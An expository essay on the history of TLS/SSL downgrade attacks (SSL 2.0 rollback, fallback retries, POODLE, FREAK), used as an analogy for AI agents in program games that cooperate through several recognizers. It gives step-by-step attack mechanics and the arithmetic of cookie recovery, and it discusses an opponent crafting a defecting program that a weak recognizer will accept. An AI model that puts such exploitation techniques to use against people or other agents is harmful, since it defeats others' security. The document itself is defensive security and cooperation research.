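# Downgrade attacks on security protocols as a precedent for AI agents that support several cooperation schemes

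## Protocol negotiation and programs that read each other's code

A downgrade attack makes the parties to a communication protocol use a weaker option than they would have chosen without interference. It becomes possible when a protocol has several versions, or supports several cryptographic algorithms, and the two ends must agree on a combination before they can communicate securely. The best-documented cases concern Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses, and its predecessor, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). Researchers have been finding such attacks since the mid-1990s, and protocol designers have been fixing the flaws that allow them for about as long.

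A similar choice among alternatives arises in the branch of game theory that studies programs able to read one another's source code. Such a program can decide whether to cooperate with another based on the other's code, and theorists have proposed several methods for making that decision. A program that supports more than one method is much like a server that supports more than one version of TLS. Researchers who work on cooperation between AI agents are also interested in this setting, since those agents are programs.

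### The cryptographic tools

TLS gives two computers a secure channel over a network that neither of them controls. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla), the standard in force since July 2026, lists three properties the channel should have. The client knows which server it has reached (authentication), only the two endpoints can read the data (confidentiality), and nobody can alter the data unnoticed (integrity). All three should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network. Such an attacker, usually called a man in the middle, can read, change, block and inject messages between two honest peers.

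The protocol builds these properties from a few standard tools. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, a public key that anyone may have and a private key that its owner keeps secret. The owner computes a digital signature from a message with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key, so a valid signature ties the message to that owner. A message authentication code (MAC) is similar but uses one secret key that both sides share. Someone who changes the message without knowing the key cannot produce the matching code. Signatures and MACs usually work on a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that should change if even one bit of the message changes.

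Two peers who have never met also need to agree on a shared secret. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, they first agree in public on a prime number p and a base g. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then raises the value it received to its own secret number, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the two messages are 8 and 19, and the shared secret is 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 19 has to work out one of the exponents to find the secret. The difficulty of doing so depends on the size of the prime. For a prime of 23 it takes a minute with pencil and paper, and for a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits nobody can do it in practice.

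RSA key exchange is simpler than Diffie-Hellman. The client generates a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public RSA key and sends it, and only the server's private key can recover it. But anyone who records the traffic and obtains that private key years later can read everything. Diffie-Hellman with fresh secret numbers for each connection avoids this, and TLS 1.3 no longer allows the RSA method.

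### A simplified handshake

Before exchanging any web page or password, the client and server run a handshake to agree on algorithms and create their keys. Most of the famous attacks target the older version of the handshake, which *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) describes in full. Leaving aside optional messages, it runs as follows.

1. The client opens with a message called ClientHello. It contains the highest protocol version the client supports, a random number, and a list of cipher suites with the client's favorite first. A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms that TLS peers agree to use together. In ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256, for example, the parts of the name stand for an elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman, RSA signatures, AES encryption with a 128-bit key in a mode called GCM, and the SHA-256 hash.
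2. The server answers with a ServerHello. For the version, it takes the lower of the client's highest and its own highest. It picks one cipher suite from the client's list and adds a random number of its own. If nothing on the list is acceptable, it reports a failure and closes the connection.
3. The server sends its certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's public key. If the chosen suite uses fresh Diffie-Hellman values, the server sends those too, with a signature over them and the two random numbers.
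4. The client replies with its own Diffie-Hellman value or, under RSA key exchange, with the encrypted secret. From the shared secret and the two random numbers, both sides now compute the same session keys.
5. Each side sends a Finished message. It contains a short code, normally 12 bytes long, which the sender computes with the new secret over a hash of every handshake message so far. The other side computes the code from its own record and compares. If the two differ, the connection ends.

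The transcript is the full record of handshake messages, and comparing its hashes in the last step is the main protection against tampering. Suppose a man in the middle removes the strong cipher suites from the ClientHello before it reaches the server. The client's transcript then contains the full list and the server's contains the shortened one, so the hashes differ and the Finished check fails. Before that check, neither side has confirmed that both saw the same offer. Dierks and Rescorla warn designers that active attackers can modify, insert or remove parts of the handshake before the peers have authenticated it.

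This check is circular because the code in the Finished message depends on a secret that the peers have just created using the method they negotiated. An attacker who can push them onto a method weak enough to break during the handshake can compute that secret and forge both Finished messages. The signature in step 3 comes earlier and uses the server's long-term key, but in TLS 1.2 it does not cover the choice of cipher suite. In TLS 1.3 the server signs the entire handshake up to that point.

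Negotiation, in short, is the exchange in which two peers settle on one mode that both support, where a mode is one specific combination of protocol version, algorithms and parameters. Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, write it as a function:

mode = Nego(config_C, config_S)

The configurations of the client and server, meaning everything each is set up to support, determine the mode they should reach when nobody interferes. Rescorla's corresponding goal for TLS 1.3 is that an attacker should not be able to make the peers negotiate anything other than what they would have negotiated without the attack. In the TLS 1.2 standard, Dierks and Rescorla were more cautious. They told application designers not to rely on TLS always finding the strongest possible connection, because a man in the middle has several ways to try to make the peers "drop down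 to the least secure method they support".

### Why old options stay enabled

A downgrade would do little harm if neither side supported anything weak, but people leave legacy algorithms switched on. Kohlweiss and colleagues point out that when both configurations include one, even perfect agreement on the transcript does not guarantee a strong mode.

Developers keep weak protocol versions and algorithms mostly for compatibility. In *What's in a Downgrade?*, Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) observe that developers tend to keep them so that their software can still talk to older software. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, scanned one million web domains with a client that offered only TLS 1.3. About 75,000 refused the connection over the protocol version or a related policy setting. A browser that dropped TLS 1.2 would cut its users off from many of those sites, and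 the users would probably blame the browser.

Keeping TLS 1.2 for those sites is reasonable, since a well-configured TLS 1.2 connection is still secure. There is much less reason to keep the oldest versions, which hardly anyone uses. When Helme's crawler connected to the most popular websites in June 2026, 576,464 sites selected TLS 1.3, 70,395 selected TLS 1.2, and only 106 selected TLS 1.0 (Helme, 2026, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*). Rescorla's text now forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

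But a crawl of this kind records the mode that a server picks for a modern visitor, while a downgrade attack depends on what the server would accept from an old one, which can be much weaker. *Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* (2026) reports on 5,982 TLS-enabled configurations for the web server Nginx, taken from public code repositories. Of these, 21.8% still permitted TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and among those that listed ciphers explicitly, 37.6% included at least one weak algorithm. The sample does not represent live servers, because over 40% of the configurations had placeholder or test hostnames and many were templates. People do copy templates, though, and outdated cipher settings were more common in abandoned repositories than in maintained ones, which suggests that neglect leaves some old options enabled after they are no longer needed.

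Scans of running machines support the same conclusion. *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (Kopriva, 2025) reports approximate counts from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A little over one million web servers still supported SSL 3.0, a protocol from the 1990s, and about 145,000 supported the even older SSL 2.0. Both counts had fallen by roughly half within a year.

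### The program game

The second half of the comparison starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
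| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if they both cooperated. Here, exploiting a player means defecting while that player cooperates, which gives the exploiter 4 and the victim 0.

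In a program game the players do not choose their actions directly. Each player submits a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then outputs an action, cooperate or defect. If the two programs are p1 and p2, then p1(p2) is the action that p1 takes after reading p2, and player i's payoff is

u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1))

where u_i looks up the pair of actions in the table. A few conventions complete the definition. Programs may use random numbers. A program that never finishes counts as having taken some default action, such as defecting. Each program also has access to its own code, so it can compare itself with the program it is reading.

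In the ordinary game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the program game, where programs can read each other's code, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee showed this in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, with a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

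A cooperation scheme is a method by which programs that read each other's source code decide whom to cooperate with. A program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, or run the other program to see what it does. An agent carries out its scheme with a recognizer, a test that takes the other program's source code and either accepts or rejects it. A recognizer is sound if it accepts only programs that will cooperate with the agent using it.

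An agent need not stop at one recognizer. A multi-scheme cooperator holds several and cooperates if any of them accepts. With three recognizers, R1, R2 and R3, the whole program fits on a line:

```
if R1(other) or R2(other) or R3(other): cooperate, else: defect
```

The reason to build such an agent is much like the reason to keep TLS 1.2 in a browser. An agent that recognizes only exact copies of itself defects against every other program, including those that would cooperate with it. Oesterheld notes that the exact-copy program fails to cooperate with any of the four more flexible programs he considers, though he proves that those four, with suitable settings, all cooperate with one another. When two programs that could have cooperated fail to recognize each other, each gets 1 instead of 3. An extra recognizer can recover those two points when it lets the agent cooperate with a partner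 it would otherwise have defected against.

A recognizer can also accept a program that will defect. The agent then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by refusing to cooperate. That loss is smaller than the two points it could gain from cooperation, but the opponent's payoff rises from 1 to 4, which is more than it would have earned by cooperating honestly. Whoever writes the opposing program therefore has a motive to look for a recognizer that will accept a defector.

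The history of TLS looks relevant here. If a server enables both a strong cipher suite and a weak one, an attacker who can steer the choice needs to break only the weak one. An agent that supports several cooperation schemes likewise cooperates if any one of its recognizers accepts the other player's code. In a TLS downgrade attack, a man in the middle interferes between two honest peers, whereas in a program game the danger comes from the other player, who also wrote the code that the recognizers read. The comparison raises the question of whether adding a cooperation scheme lowers an agent's security to that of its worst recognizer.

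## From SSL 2.0 to POODLE, 1995–2014

In SSL 2.0, which Netscape released in 1995, an attacker on the network could force a connection onto the weakest cipher that both ends supported without either end detecting it. The client and server sent their cipher preferences unencrypted at the start of the handshake, and no later step confirmed that these had arrived unchanged. Many programs offered the RC4 cipher both with a full 128-bit key and in an "export" form with only 40 secret bits, because United States law restricted the export of strong encryption. If the attacker deleted the 128-bit entry in transit, only the 40-bit one remained. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

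*Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1996) described SSL 2.0 as providing "least common denominator" security. As long as a weak cipher stayed on the list, the strong ones gave no extra protection against an attacker who could alter messages.

### The Finished message and the padding marker

*SSL 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1996) countered this attack with the Finished message, which carries a code computed over the handshake transcript and so exposes an edited cipher list. The code depends on the master secret, a 48-byte value from which both sides also derive their session keys. An attacker who cracks a 40-bit session key cannot work back to the master secret, and so cannot forge the code. The attacker would have to break the key exchange while the handshake was still running, as FREAK and Logjam did with weakened export keys in 2015.

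But the Finished message of SSL 3.0 could only protect connections that used SSL 3.0. Servers of the period accepted both SSL 2.0 and SSL 3.0, so an attacker could rewrite a client's SSL 3.0 hello to look like an SSL 2.0 hello, and the two sides would then run SSL 2.0. The Finished messages of SSL 2.0 contain neither version numbers nor cipher suites, as *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0* (Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern, 1998) pointed out, so changing the version also removed the check that would have exposed the change.

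Paul Kocher, one of the designers of SSL 3.0, put a warning to the server inside an encrypted part of the SSL 2.0 handshake, where an attacker could not reach it. In SSL 2.0 the client always sends its secret encrypted with the server's RSA key, after filling the rest of the block with random padding. A client that supports SSL 3.0 but is using SSL 2.0 sets the last eight padding bytes to the value 3. An old server ignores the padding and continues the connection. A server that supports SSL 3.0 decrypts the block, finds the eight 3s and reports an error, because two programs that support SSL 3.0 should never use SSL 2.0 with each other. A genuine SSL 2.0 client would produce the same eight bytes by chance less than once in 10^19 connections. TLS 1.3 later adopted a similar marker, which the server places in its reply.

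Freier and colleagues described one of the marker's gaps themselves. An attacker who could crack a 40-bit key before the connection timed out could encrypt the same key again with ordinary padding and substitute that message for the original. They wrote that anyone worried about such an attacker should not be using 40-bit keys.

Session resumption, which lets two peers reconnect using the secret from an earlier session, left another gap. Wagner and Schneier suspected that it might interact badly with the marker but could not find an attack. Two years later Mitchell and colleagues found one with a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a protocol. A client that resumes a session sends no new RSA-encrypted secret, so there is no padding to hold the marker, and an attacker can roll the connection back to SSL 2.0 undetected. Wagner and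 Schneier had already suggested that servers prevent this by keeping SSL 2.0 and SSL 3.0 sessions in separate stores.

The marker also worked only if servers checked it. In 2005 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, warned that one of its compatibility options disabled the check. If a program enabled that option, either directly or through a setting that turned on all such workarounds, a man in the middle could force the connection to use SSL 2.0 even when both sides supported something better (OpenSSL, 2005).

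### Confusing one key exchange with another

Wagner and Schneier thought well of SSL 3.0 overall and expected its designers to fix its flaws without rebuilding it. Their most serious finding was that the server's signature on its temporary key-exchange values did not cover the name of the algorithm those values belonged to. The client inferred the algorithm from the cipher suite, which an attacker could change in transit.

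1. The client asks for a suite with temporary RSA keys. The attacker changes the request so that the server chooses Diffie-Hellman, and changes the server's reply so that the client still expects RSA.
2. The server signs and sends its Diffie-Hellman values, a prime p, a base g and its public value.
3. The client checks the signature, which is genuine. It then reads p as an RSA modulus and g as an RSA exponent.
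4. The client encrypts its secret k by the RSA method and sends k^g mod p.
5. The attacker recovers k by taking the g-th root modulo p.

RSA is secure because its modulus is the product of two large, secret primes. When the modulus is itself prime, taking the root is easy. With the small numbers from the Diffie-Hellman example earlier, p = 23 and g = 5, a client with the secret 7 would send 7^5 mod 23, which is 17. To recover the secret, the attacker needs an exponent that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by p − 1 = 22. That exponent is 9, and 17^9 mod 23 is 7. A computer can do the same calculation quickly for a prime of realistic size.

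Meanwhile the attacker completes an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange with the server. The attacker now knows the secrets on both sides, and can forge both Finished messages and read or alter everything that follows. The server's strong signing key and strong prime don't prevent this, because the client uses the prime for a different purpose than the server does.

Netscape's reference code was not vulnerable because it checked the length of the values carefully enough to notice the substitution, but the specification did not require this check. Wagner and Schneier said the flaw arose because the signature broke the general rule to "authenticate what was meant, not what was said". Under that rule, the server should have signed the name of the algorithm along with the numbers.

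They found a related omission in the Finished message, which does not cover the "change cipher spec" message that switches on the new protection. If the peers had agreed on a suite with a MAC but no encryption, an attacker could delete the switching messages, strip off the MACs and alter the data freely. An early version of Netscape's code lacked the check that would have stopped this, and a developer added it after hearing of the attack.

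### Why browsers retried with older versions

By the end of the 1990s, a careful implementation of SSL 3.0 or TLS could negotiate versions safely. Browser developers then undermined this protection to connect to servers that handled negotiation incorrectly.

When the first TLS 1.0 clients appeared, some SSL 3.0 servers would not accept their connections. *Managing and removing automatic version rollback in TLS Clients* (Pettersen, 2014) reports that certain servers rejected any version number higher than their own instead of answering with the highest version they supported. Others failed later because they expected a different version number inside the encrypted secret. Browser makers could not fix other people's servers, so they had the browser start a new connection and announce an older version as its highest. They did much the same when TLS 1.1 and TLS 1.2 came out.

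Whether a page loaded could depend on how the server failed. Eric Lawrence, who worked on Internet Explorer, recalled in text/plain's *TLS Fallbacks are Dead* (2016) that some servers ended the connection with the underlying network protocol's normal closing signal. The browser then retried with an older version of the security protocol, and the page loaded slowly. Other servers sent an abrupt reset, and the page did not load.

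Such a retry is called fallback, in which a program tries a weaker option after a stronger one has failed. The checks within a single handshake cannot detect that an attacker forced it. Suppose a browser and a server both support TLS 1.2, and an attacker cuts off every connection attempt until the browser offers SSL 3.0 as its highest version. The server receives that offer unaltered and accepts it. The two sides' transcripts of this handshake match, so the Finished check succeeds. Neither transcript includes the earlier, broken connections, which contain the evidence of interference.

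Downgrades sometimes happened without an attacker. In the slides for *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, Hanno Böck described browsers dropping from TLS 1.0 to SSL 3.0 because the internet connection was poor. SSL 3.0 gives a browser no way to name the site it wants on a server that hosts several, so his visitors received the wrong certificate. His server was working correctly, but Mozilla kept Firefox's retries with older versions to accommodate faulty servers.

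People who worked on TLS knew the danger. Pettersen (2006) warned that fallback mechanisms might disable security features. In February 2014 he wrote that if someone found a hole in an older version, browsers would turn out to be "intentionally designed to be vulnerable" to rollback. Eight months later, three Google researchers disclosed such a hole in SSL 3.0.

### POODLE

*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) describes the attack, whose name stands for Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption. It steals secrets such as login cookies, the short strings that a browser sends with each request to show that its user has already signed in. Someone who has the cookie can usually act as that user. The attacker needs control of the network between the browser and the site, and a script running in the victim's browser. Getting the script there is not difficult, because it can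 run on any web page the victim visits, including an unencrypted page that the attacker has altered in transit.

The weakness is in how SSL 3.0 uses block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes. The sender computes a MAC over the message, adds padding to fill the last block and then encrypts everything. The last byte of padding gives the number of padding bytes before it. SSL 3.0 allows those earlier bytes to have any value, and the MAC does not cover them, so the receiver cannot tell whether someone has changed them.

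The blocks are also chained together. If C_i is the i-th encrypted block and D_K is decryption with the session key, the receiver recovers the i-th block of plaintext as

P_i = D_K(C_i) ⊕ C_(i−1)

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Anyone on the network can read the encrypted blocks, but only the two peers can compute D_K. POODLE uses the server to learn one byte of D_K(C_i) at a time.

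1. The attacker breaks each connection attempt that offers TLS 1.2, 1.1 or 1.0, and the browser retries until it offers SSL 3.0. That handshake completes normally.
2. The script makes the browser send a request to the target site, and the browser attaches the cookie. By choosing the lengths of the web address and the request body, the script ensures that the last block, C_n, consists entirely of padding, and that the unknown cookie byte is the last byte of an earlier block, C_i.
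3. The attacker intercepts the encrypted request, replaces C_n with a copy of C_i and sends it on.
4. The server decrypts the copied block and reads its last byte as the padding length. If that byte happens to be 15, the server discards the whole block. What remains is the original message with its valid MAC, and the server accepts it. With any other value the server removes the wrong number of bytes, the MAC check almost certainly fails, and the connection closes.
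5. If the server accepts, the attacker calculates the cookie byte. If it refuses, the attacker tries again with a new request.

The calculation in step 5 needs only values that the attacker can see. Acceptance means that the last byte of D_K(C_i) ⊕ C_(n−1) is 15. Combining this with the decryption formula gives

last byte of P_i = 15 ⊕ last byte of C_(n−1) ⊕ last byte of C_(i−1)

Suppose those two encrypted bytes are 9A and F4 in hexadecimal, where 15 is written 0F. Then 0F ⊕ 9A ⊕ F4 = 61, which is the code for the letter "a". The script shifts the cookie by one position by making the address one byte longer or shorter, and adjusts the body to keep the total length the same. The attacker then starts on the next byte.

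Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/256, because the decrypted byte is effectively random and has 256 possible values. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explained on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2014) that a failed attempt forces a new handshake and therefore a new key. Each attempt is therefore independent of the last, and the attacker needs 256 on average, compared with about 128 if they could work through a list of 256 candidates. In about 37% of cases, the byte is still unknown after 256 attempts.

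For a 16-byte cookie the expected cost is

16 × 256 = 4,096 requests

and roughly two attacks in three would need between 3,100 and 5,100. Finding the length of the cookie takes at most 16 more. If the script managed ten requests a second, the whole attack would take about seven minutes. Guessing the complete cookie in one go would mean searching 256^16 possibilities, a number with 39 digits. The server's reaction lets the attacker confirm each byte separately, so the work for the 16 bytes adds up instead of multiplying.

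Wagner and Schneier had come close to this attack in 1996. They discussed an existing attack on IPsec, another encryption protocol, in which the attacker also replaces the final block, relies on the receiver ignoring the padding, and needs about 256 trials per byte. They noted that the SSL record format was rather similar and that a modified version of the attack might conceivably work against it. They thought web servers were probably safe because these did not usually encrypt very short blocks. POODLE avoids that obstacle by using a script to arrange the message.

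TLS specifies the value of every padding byte. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, calculated in ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014) that a copied block would pass this stricter check with a probability of 2^−64 or 2^−128, depending on the block size. But some manufacturers had reused their SSL 3.0 decoding code for TLS, so their products never checked the padding. In ImperialViolet's *The POODLE bites again* (2014), Langley reported finding major sites behind such equipment from F5 and A10. POODLE worked against those sites over TLS, without a downgrade.

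### Signaling a fallback or removing the old version

Möller and Langley had already been working on a general repair for the retries. Chrome and Google's servers had used it since February 2014, and it became a standard the following year, in Moeller and Langley (2015), *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*. A client that retries with a lower version adds an extra entry, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, to its list of cipher suites. The entry has the code 0x56, 0x00 and does not stand for any real algorithms. An old server skips it, as it would any suite it does not recognize. An updated server applies one rule:

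```
if the signal is present and
   server's highest version > version in ClientHello:
       refuse the connection
```

In the POODLE scenario, the browser's final attempt offers SSL 3.0 together with the signal. Because the server supports TLS 1.2, the browser should not have needed to fall back that far, so the server refuses the connection with an "inappropriate fallback" alert. If the server supports nothing above SSL 3.0, the connection goes ahead. The attacker cannot delete the signal from the ClientHello, because the Finished check, which POODLE does not break, would then fail.

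A brief network fault can also trigger a retry, so a refusal does not prove an attack. Moeller and Langley therefore advise a client that retries after network faults to respond to the alert by trying its highest version again. They also warn that the signal is no substitute for servers that negotiate versions properly.

The main limitation is that both sides must support it. Browsers without the update don't send the signal, and servers without it ignore the signal, so most connections were still unprotected in October 2014. Pettersen had proposed a rule that only clients would need to adopt. If a server's reply included a particular TLS extension, the client would treat a version failure as an attack and refuse to fall back. The extension was introduced to fix an unrelated flaw, but its standard also reminded developers that servers must tolerate newer versions. A version failure was therefore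 unlikely to be the server's fault. In July 2012 about 71% of servers supported the extension, and fewer than 0.14% of those mishandled newer versions, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

Disabling SSL 3.0 was simpler, and either side could do it alone. Möller (2014) announced the attack on Google's security blog in *This POODLE bites* and recommended the signal instead, because disabling SSL 3.0 still caused "significant compatibility problems". As a compromise, a browser could stop retrying with SSL 3.0 but still accept it from a server that negotiated it correctly.

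| Repair | Who must act | What stops working | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback signal | Both client and server | Very little | Downgrades when either side lacks the signal |
| No retry with SSL 3.0 | Client | Servers that browsers can reach only through that retry | Forced retries with TLS 1.1 or 1.0 |
| SSL 3.0 disabled | Client or server | Peers that support nothing newer | Forced retries with TLS 1.1 or 1.0 |

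Measurements suggested that removing SSL 3.0 would break little. Mozilla (2014) reported that it accounted for about 0.3% of Firefox's secure connections and that about 0.42% of the million most popular domains relied on it in some way. Internet Explorer 6 was the only remaining browser without TLS 1.0 support, though many sites still had visitors who used it. Wheeler (2014), in *POODLE attack against SSLv3*, considered the signal a good longer-term measure but argued for disabling SSL 3.0 at once, because the signal was still a draft with patchy support while TLS 1.0 was available nearly everywhere. Disabling SSL 3.0 first was the better choice that autumn, because a site could protect all its visitors immediately without waiting for their browsers to change.

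The small numbers make it harder to explain why SSL 3.0 survived for 15 years after it was replaced. *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes the delay to competition. When one browser drops an old protocol, its users find that certain sites no longer open, and some of them switch to a competitor that still opens them. Very few users switch browsers for better security. The browser makers could have avoided this by agreeing years earlier on a common date to drop SSL 3.0.

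POODLE gave browser makers and server operators a reason to act at the same time. Chrome stopped retrying with SSL 3.0 on November 18, 2014, and Firefox removed the protocol on December 1. Feisty Duck's *Cryptography & Security Newsletter* reported that support for it among the servers in one regular survey had fallen to 60.6% by November. In June 2015, *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues) prohibited its use. Barnes and colleagues noted that RC4, the protocol's only widely used alternative to block ciphers, was also unsafe, which left SSL 3.0 with no suitable way to protect data.

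Browser developers then removed the remaining retries. Chrome's team found that only 0.0017% of TLS connections triggered one. Lawrence thought that figure was probably too high, because ordinary connection faults also trigger retries. Firefox 37 and Chrome 50 no longer fell back at all.

### How forced failures choose the version

The negotiation function introduced earlier, mode = Nego(config_C, config_S), depends only on what the client and server support. Retries add another input. Suppose a client moves down one version after each failure. After k failures, the peers arrive at

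mode = Nego(config_C without its k highest versions, config_S)

Three failed connection attempts are enough to make a browser that supports TLS 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and SSL 3.0 fall back to SSL 3.0. Each handshake protects its own messages, but nothing protects the count of failed attempts, which an attacker can raise by breaking connections.

Mitchell and colleagues observed in 1998 that an intruder can make an SSL handshake fail by sending an arbitrary message, and they classed this as denial of service. That description fits a client that gives up after a failure. If the client instead retries with a weaker protocol version, the intruder can influence which version the peers use, and the failures act as an unauthenticated negotiation channel. The same applies to any program that switches to a less secure method after an error, including an AI agent. TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV protects part of this channel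 by recording the retry in the transcript, which the handshake authenticates. A client that never retries with an older version doesn't need this signal.

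## FREAK and Logjam, 2015

In 2015 researchers published two attacks that made modern browsers use 512-bit keys, a size that dated from United States export rules of the 1990s. FREAK, disclosed in March, worked against RSA key exchange, and Logjam, disclosed in May, worked against Diffie-Hellman. Both attacks took place within a single handshake, which the Finished check should have protected, and did not make the browser retry with an older protocol version.

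### Export-grade cryptography

When Netscape created SSL, US export rules required American companies to weaken any encryption they shipped abroad. The rules limited cipher keys to 40 bits and RSA encryption keys to 512 bits. Green (2015) explains in *Attack of the week* that, in theory, this allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to read the traffic while leaving the encryption good enough for business. American servers needed strong keys for some browsers and weak keys for others, and cipher suite negotiation let them support both.

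An ordinary RSA key exchange uses the server's public key, which might be 2,048 bits long, from its certificate. In an export RSA suite, the server instead creates a temporary key of at most 512 bits, signs it with its long-term key and sends it in an extra message called ServerKeyExchange. Export Diffie-Hellman uses the same messages as ordinary Diffie-Hellman, but with a prime of at most 512 bits.

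Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 deprecated the export suites. Many libraries and servers kept them for compatibility with old clients, and some server software enabled them by default. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) traced the most common 512-bit prime on the web to the Apache web server, whose developers had added it in 2005, five years after the rules changed.

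Few people had worried about these leftovers, and FREAK showed that their reasons were unsound. Green gives three: modern browsers did not offer export suites, hardly any servers were thought to support them, and an attacker would apparently have to break a new key for every connection. People also expected TLS to protect a client that allowed only strong options, whatever else the server supported.

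### How TLS libraries combined their modes

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) made the discovery by systematically testing TLS software for *A Messy State of the Union*, which they first presented in 2015. The TLS standard lists the messages for each kind of handshake separately. Programmers have to combine these lists into a state machine, the part of a program that tracks the messages so far and determines which may come next.

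Beurdouche and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary cipher suites. A programmer who wants to reuse code might combine them like this:

```
suite 1:   Hello, A, B, Finished
suite 2:   Hello, C, D, Finished
combined:  Hello, A or C, B or D, Finished
```

The combined version handles both suites, but it also accepts Hello, A, D, Finished, which belongs to neither. No honest server would send that sequence, and the Finished check should expose an attacker who did. Until that check, however, the client is running a protocol that nobody has analyzed. If message C carries the server's signature, a client that accepts D without C has skipped authentication.

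To find such errors, the researchers generated "deviant traces", sequences that are valid up to their last message. If V is the set of valid sequences and their beginnings, then a sequence σ followed by a message m is deviant when

σ ∈ V but σ; m ∉ V

A correct program accepts σ and rejects m. Some traces skipped a required message, others repeated an earlier one, and "hops" began with the messages of one kind of handshake and continued with a message from another. The team ran the traces against each library with a tool called FlexTLS, then read the source code wherever a library accepted a message it should have rejected.

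The GnuTLS client passed all 83 of its tests. The OpenSSL client failed 3 of 83, Java's server failed 46 of 94, and the client in Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET, failed 32 of 35. Many of these bugs were not exploitable, but a library with few bugs could still be unsafe, as one of OpenSSL's three bugs led to FREAK. The researchers found serious flaws in six of eight libraries and built ten practical attacks.

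One of the worst flaws affected Java clients, which allowed a server to skip almost every handshake message. An attacker could send a site's public certificate and go straight to the Finished message. Because no key exchange had taken place, Java computed the code expected in that message with an empty master secret, and the attacker could do the same. The client then identified the attacker as the certificate's owner, such as PayPal, and sent its data unencrypted.

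In another attack, a downgrade, a man in the middle removed the ServerKeyExchange message from an elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman handshake. Clients based on OpenSSL or on NSS, the library in Firefox, then used the long-term key in the server's certificate instead of a fresh one. The Finished check eventually failed, but a browser feature called False Start sends the first data before the server's Finished message arrives. An attacker could record that data and decrypt it if they later obtained the server's private key.

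### FREAK

The researchers found the FREAK bug by sending a ServerKeyExchange message during an ordinary RSA handshake, which should never include one. OpenSSL, Mono and Apple's SecureTransport accepted the message. Their old export code then replaced the strong key from the certificate with the 512-bit key in the message, even though the client had not offered export RSA.

The name stands for "factoring RSA export keys". Beurdouche and colleagues describe the attack message by message:

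1. The client sends a ClientHello that offers ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the offer to export RSA and leaves the client's random number as it is.
2. The server chooses export RSA in its ServerHello. The attacker changes this back to ordinary RSA.
3. The server sends its certificate, and the attacker forwards it.
4. The server sends a 512-bit RSA key in a ServerKeyExchange message, with a signature over the key and the two random numbers. The attacker forwards this too.
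5. The client accepts the message and replaces the strong key with the weak one.
6. The client encrypts its secret with the weak key and sends it, followed by its Finished message.
7. The attacker, who has factored the weak key, decrypts the secret, computes the session keys and sends the client a valid Finished message in the server's name.

The attacker can now read whatever the client sends and answer as the server.

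Factoring the 512-bit key into its two primes reveals the private key. According to Green, Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania, did this on rented Amazon computers in about 7.5 hours and for $104 per key. Browsers don't wait that long for a handshake, so the attacker had to factor the key beforehand. This was possible because Apache's standard TLS module made one export key when the server started and reused it until the next restart, since creating RSA keys is slow. An attacker could connect as an ordinary visitor, collect the key, factor it, and then intercept other people's connections for days. The server would sign the same weak key again for each new connection.

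The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the whole internet and found that support for export RSA was far more common than experts had assumed. They repeated the scans daily after the announcement on March 3.

| Servers that accepted export RSA | March 3 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% |
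| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| HTTPS servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

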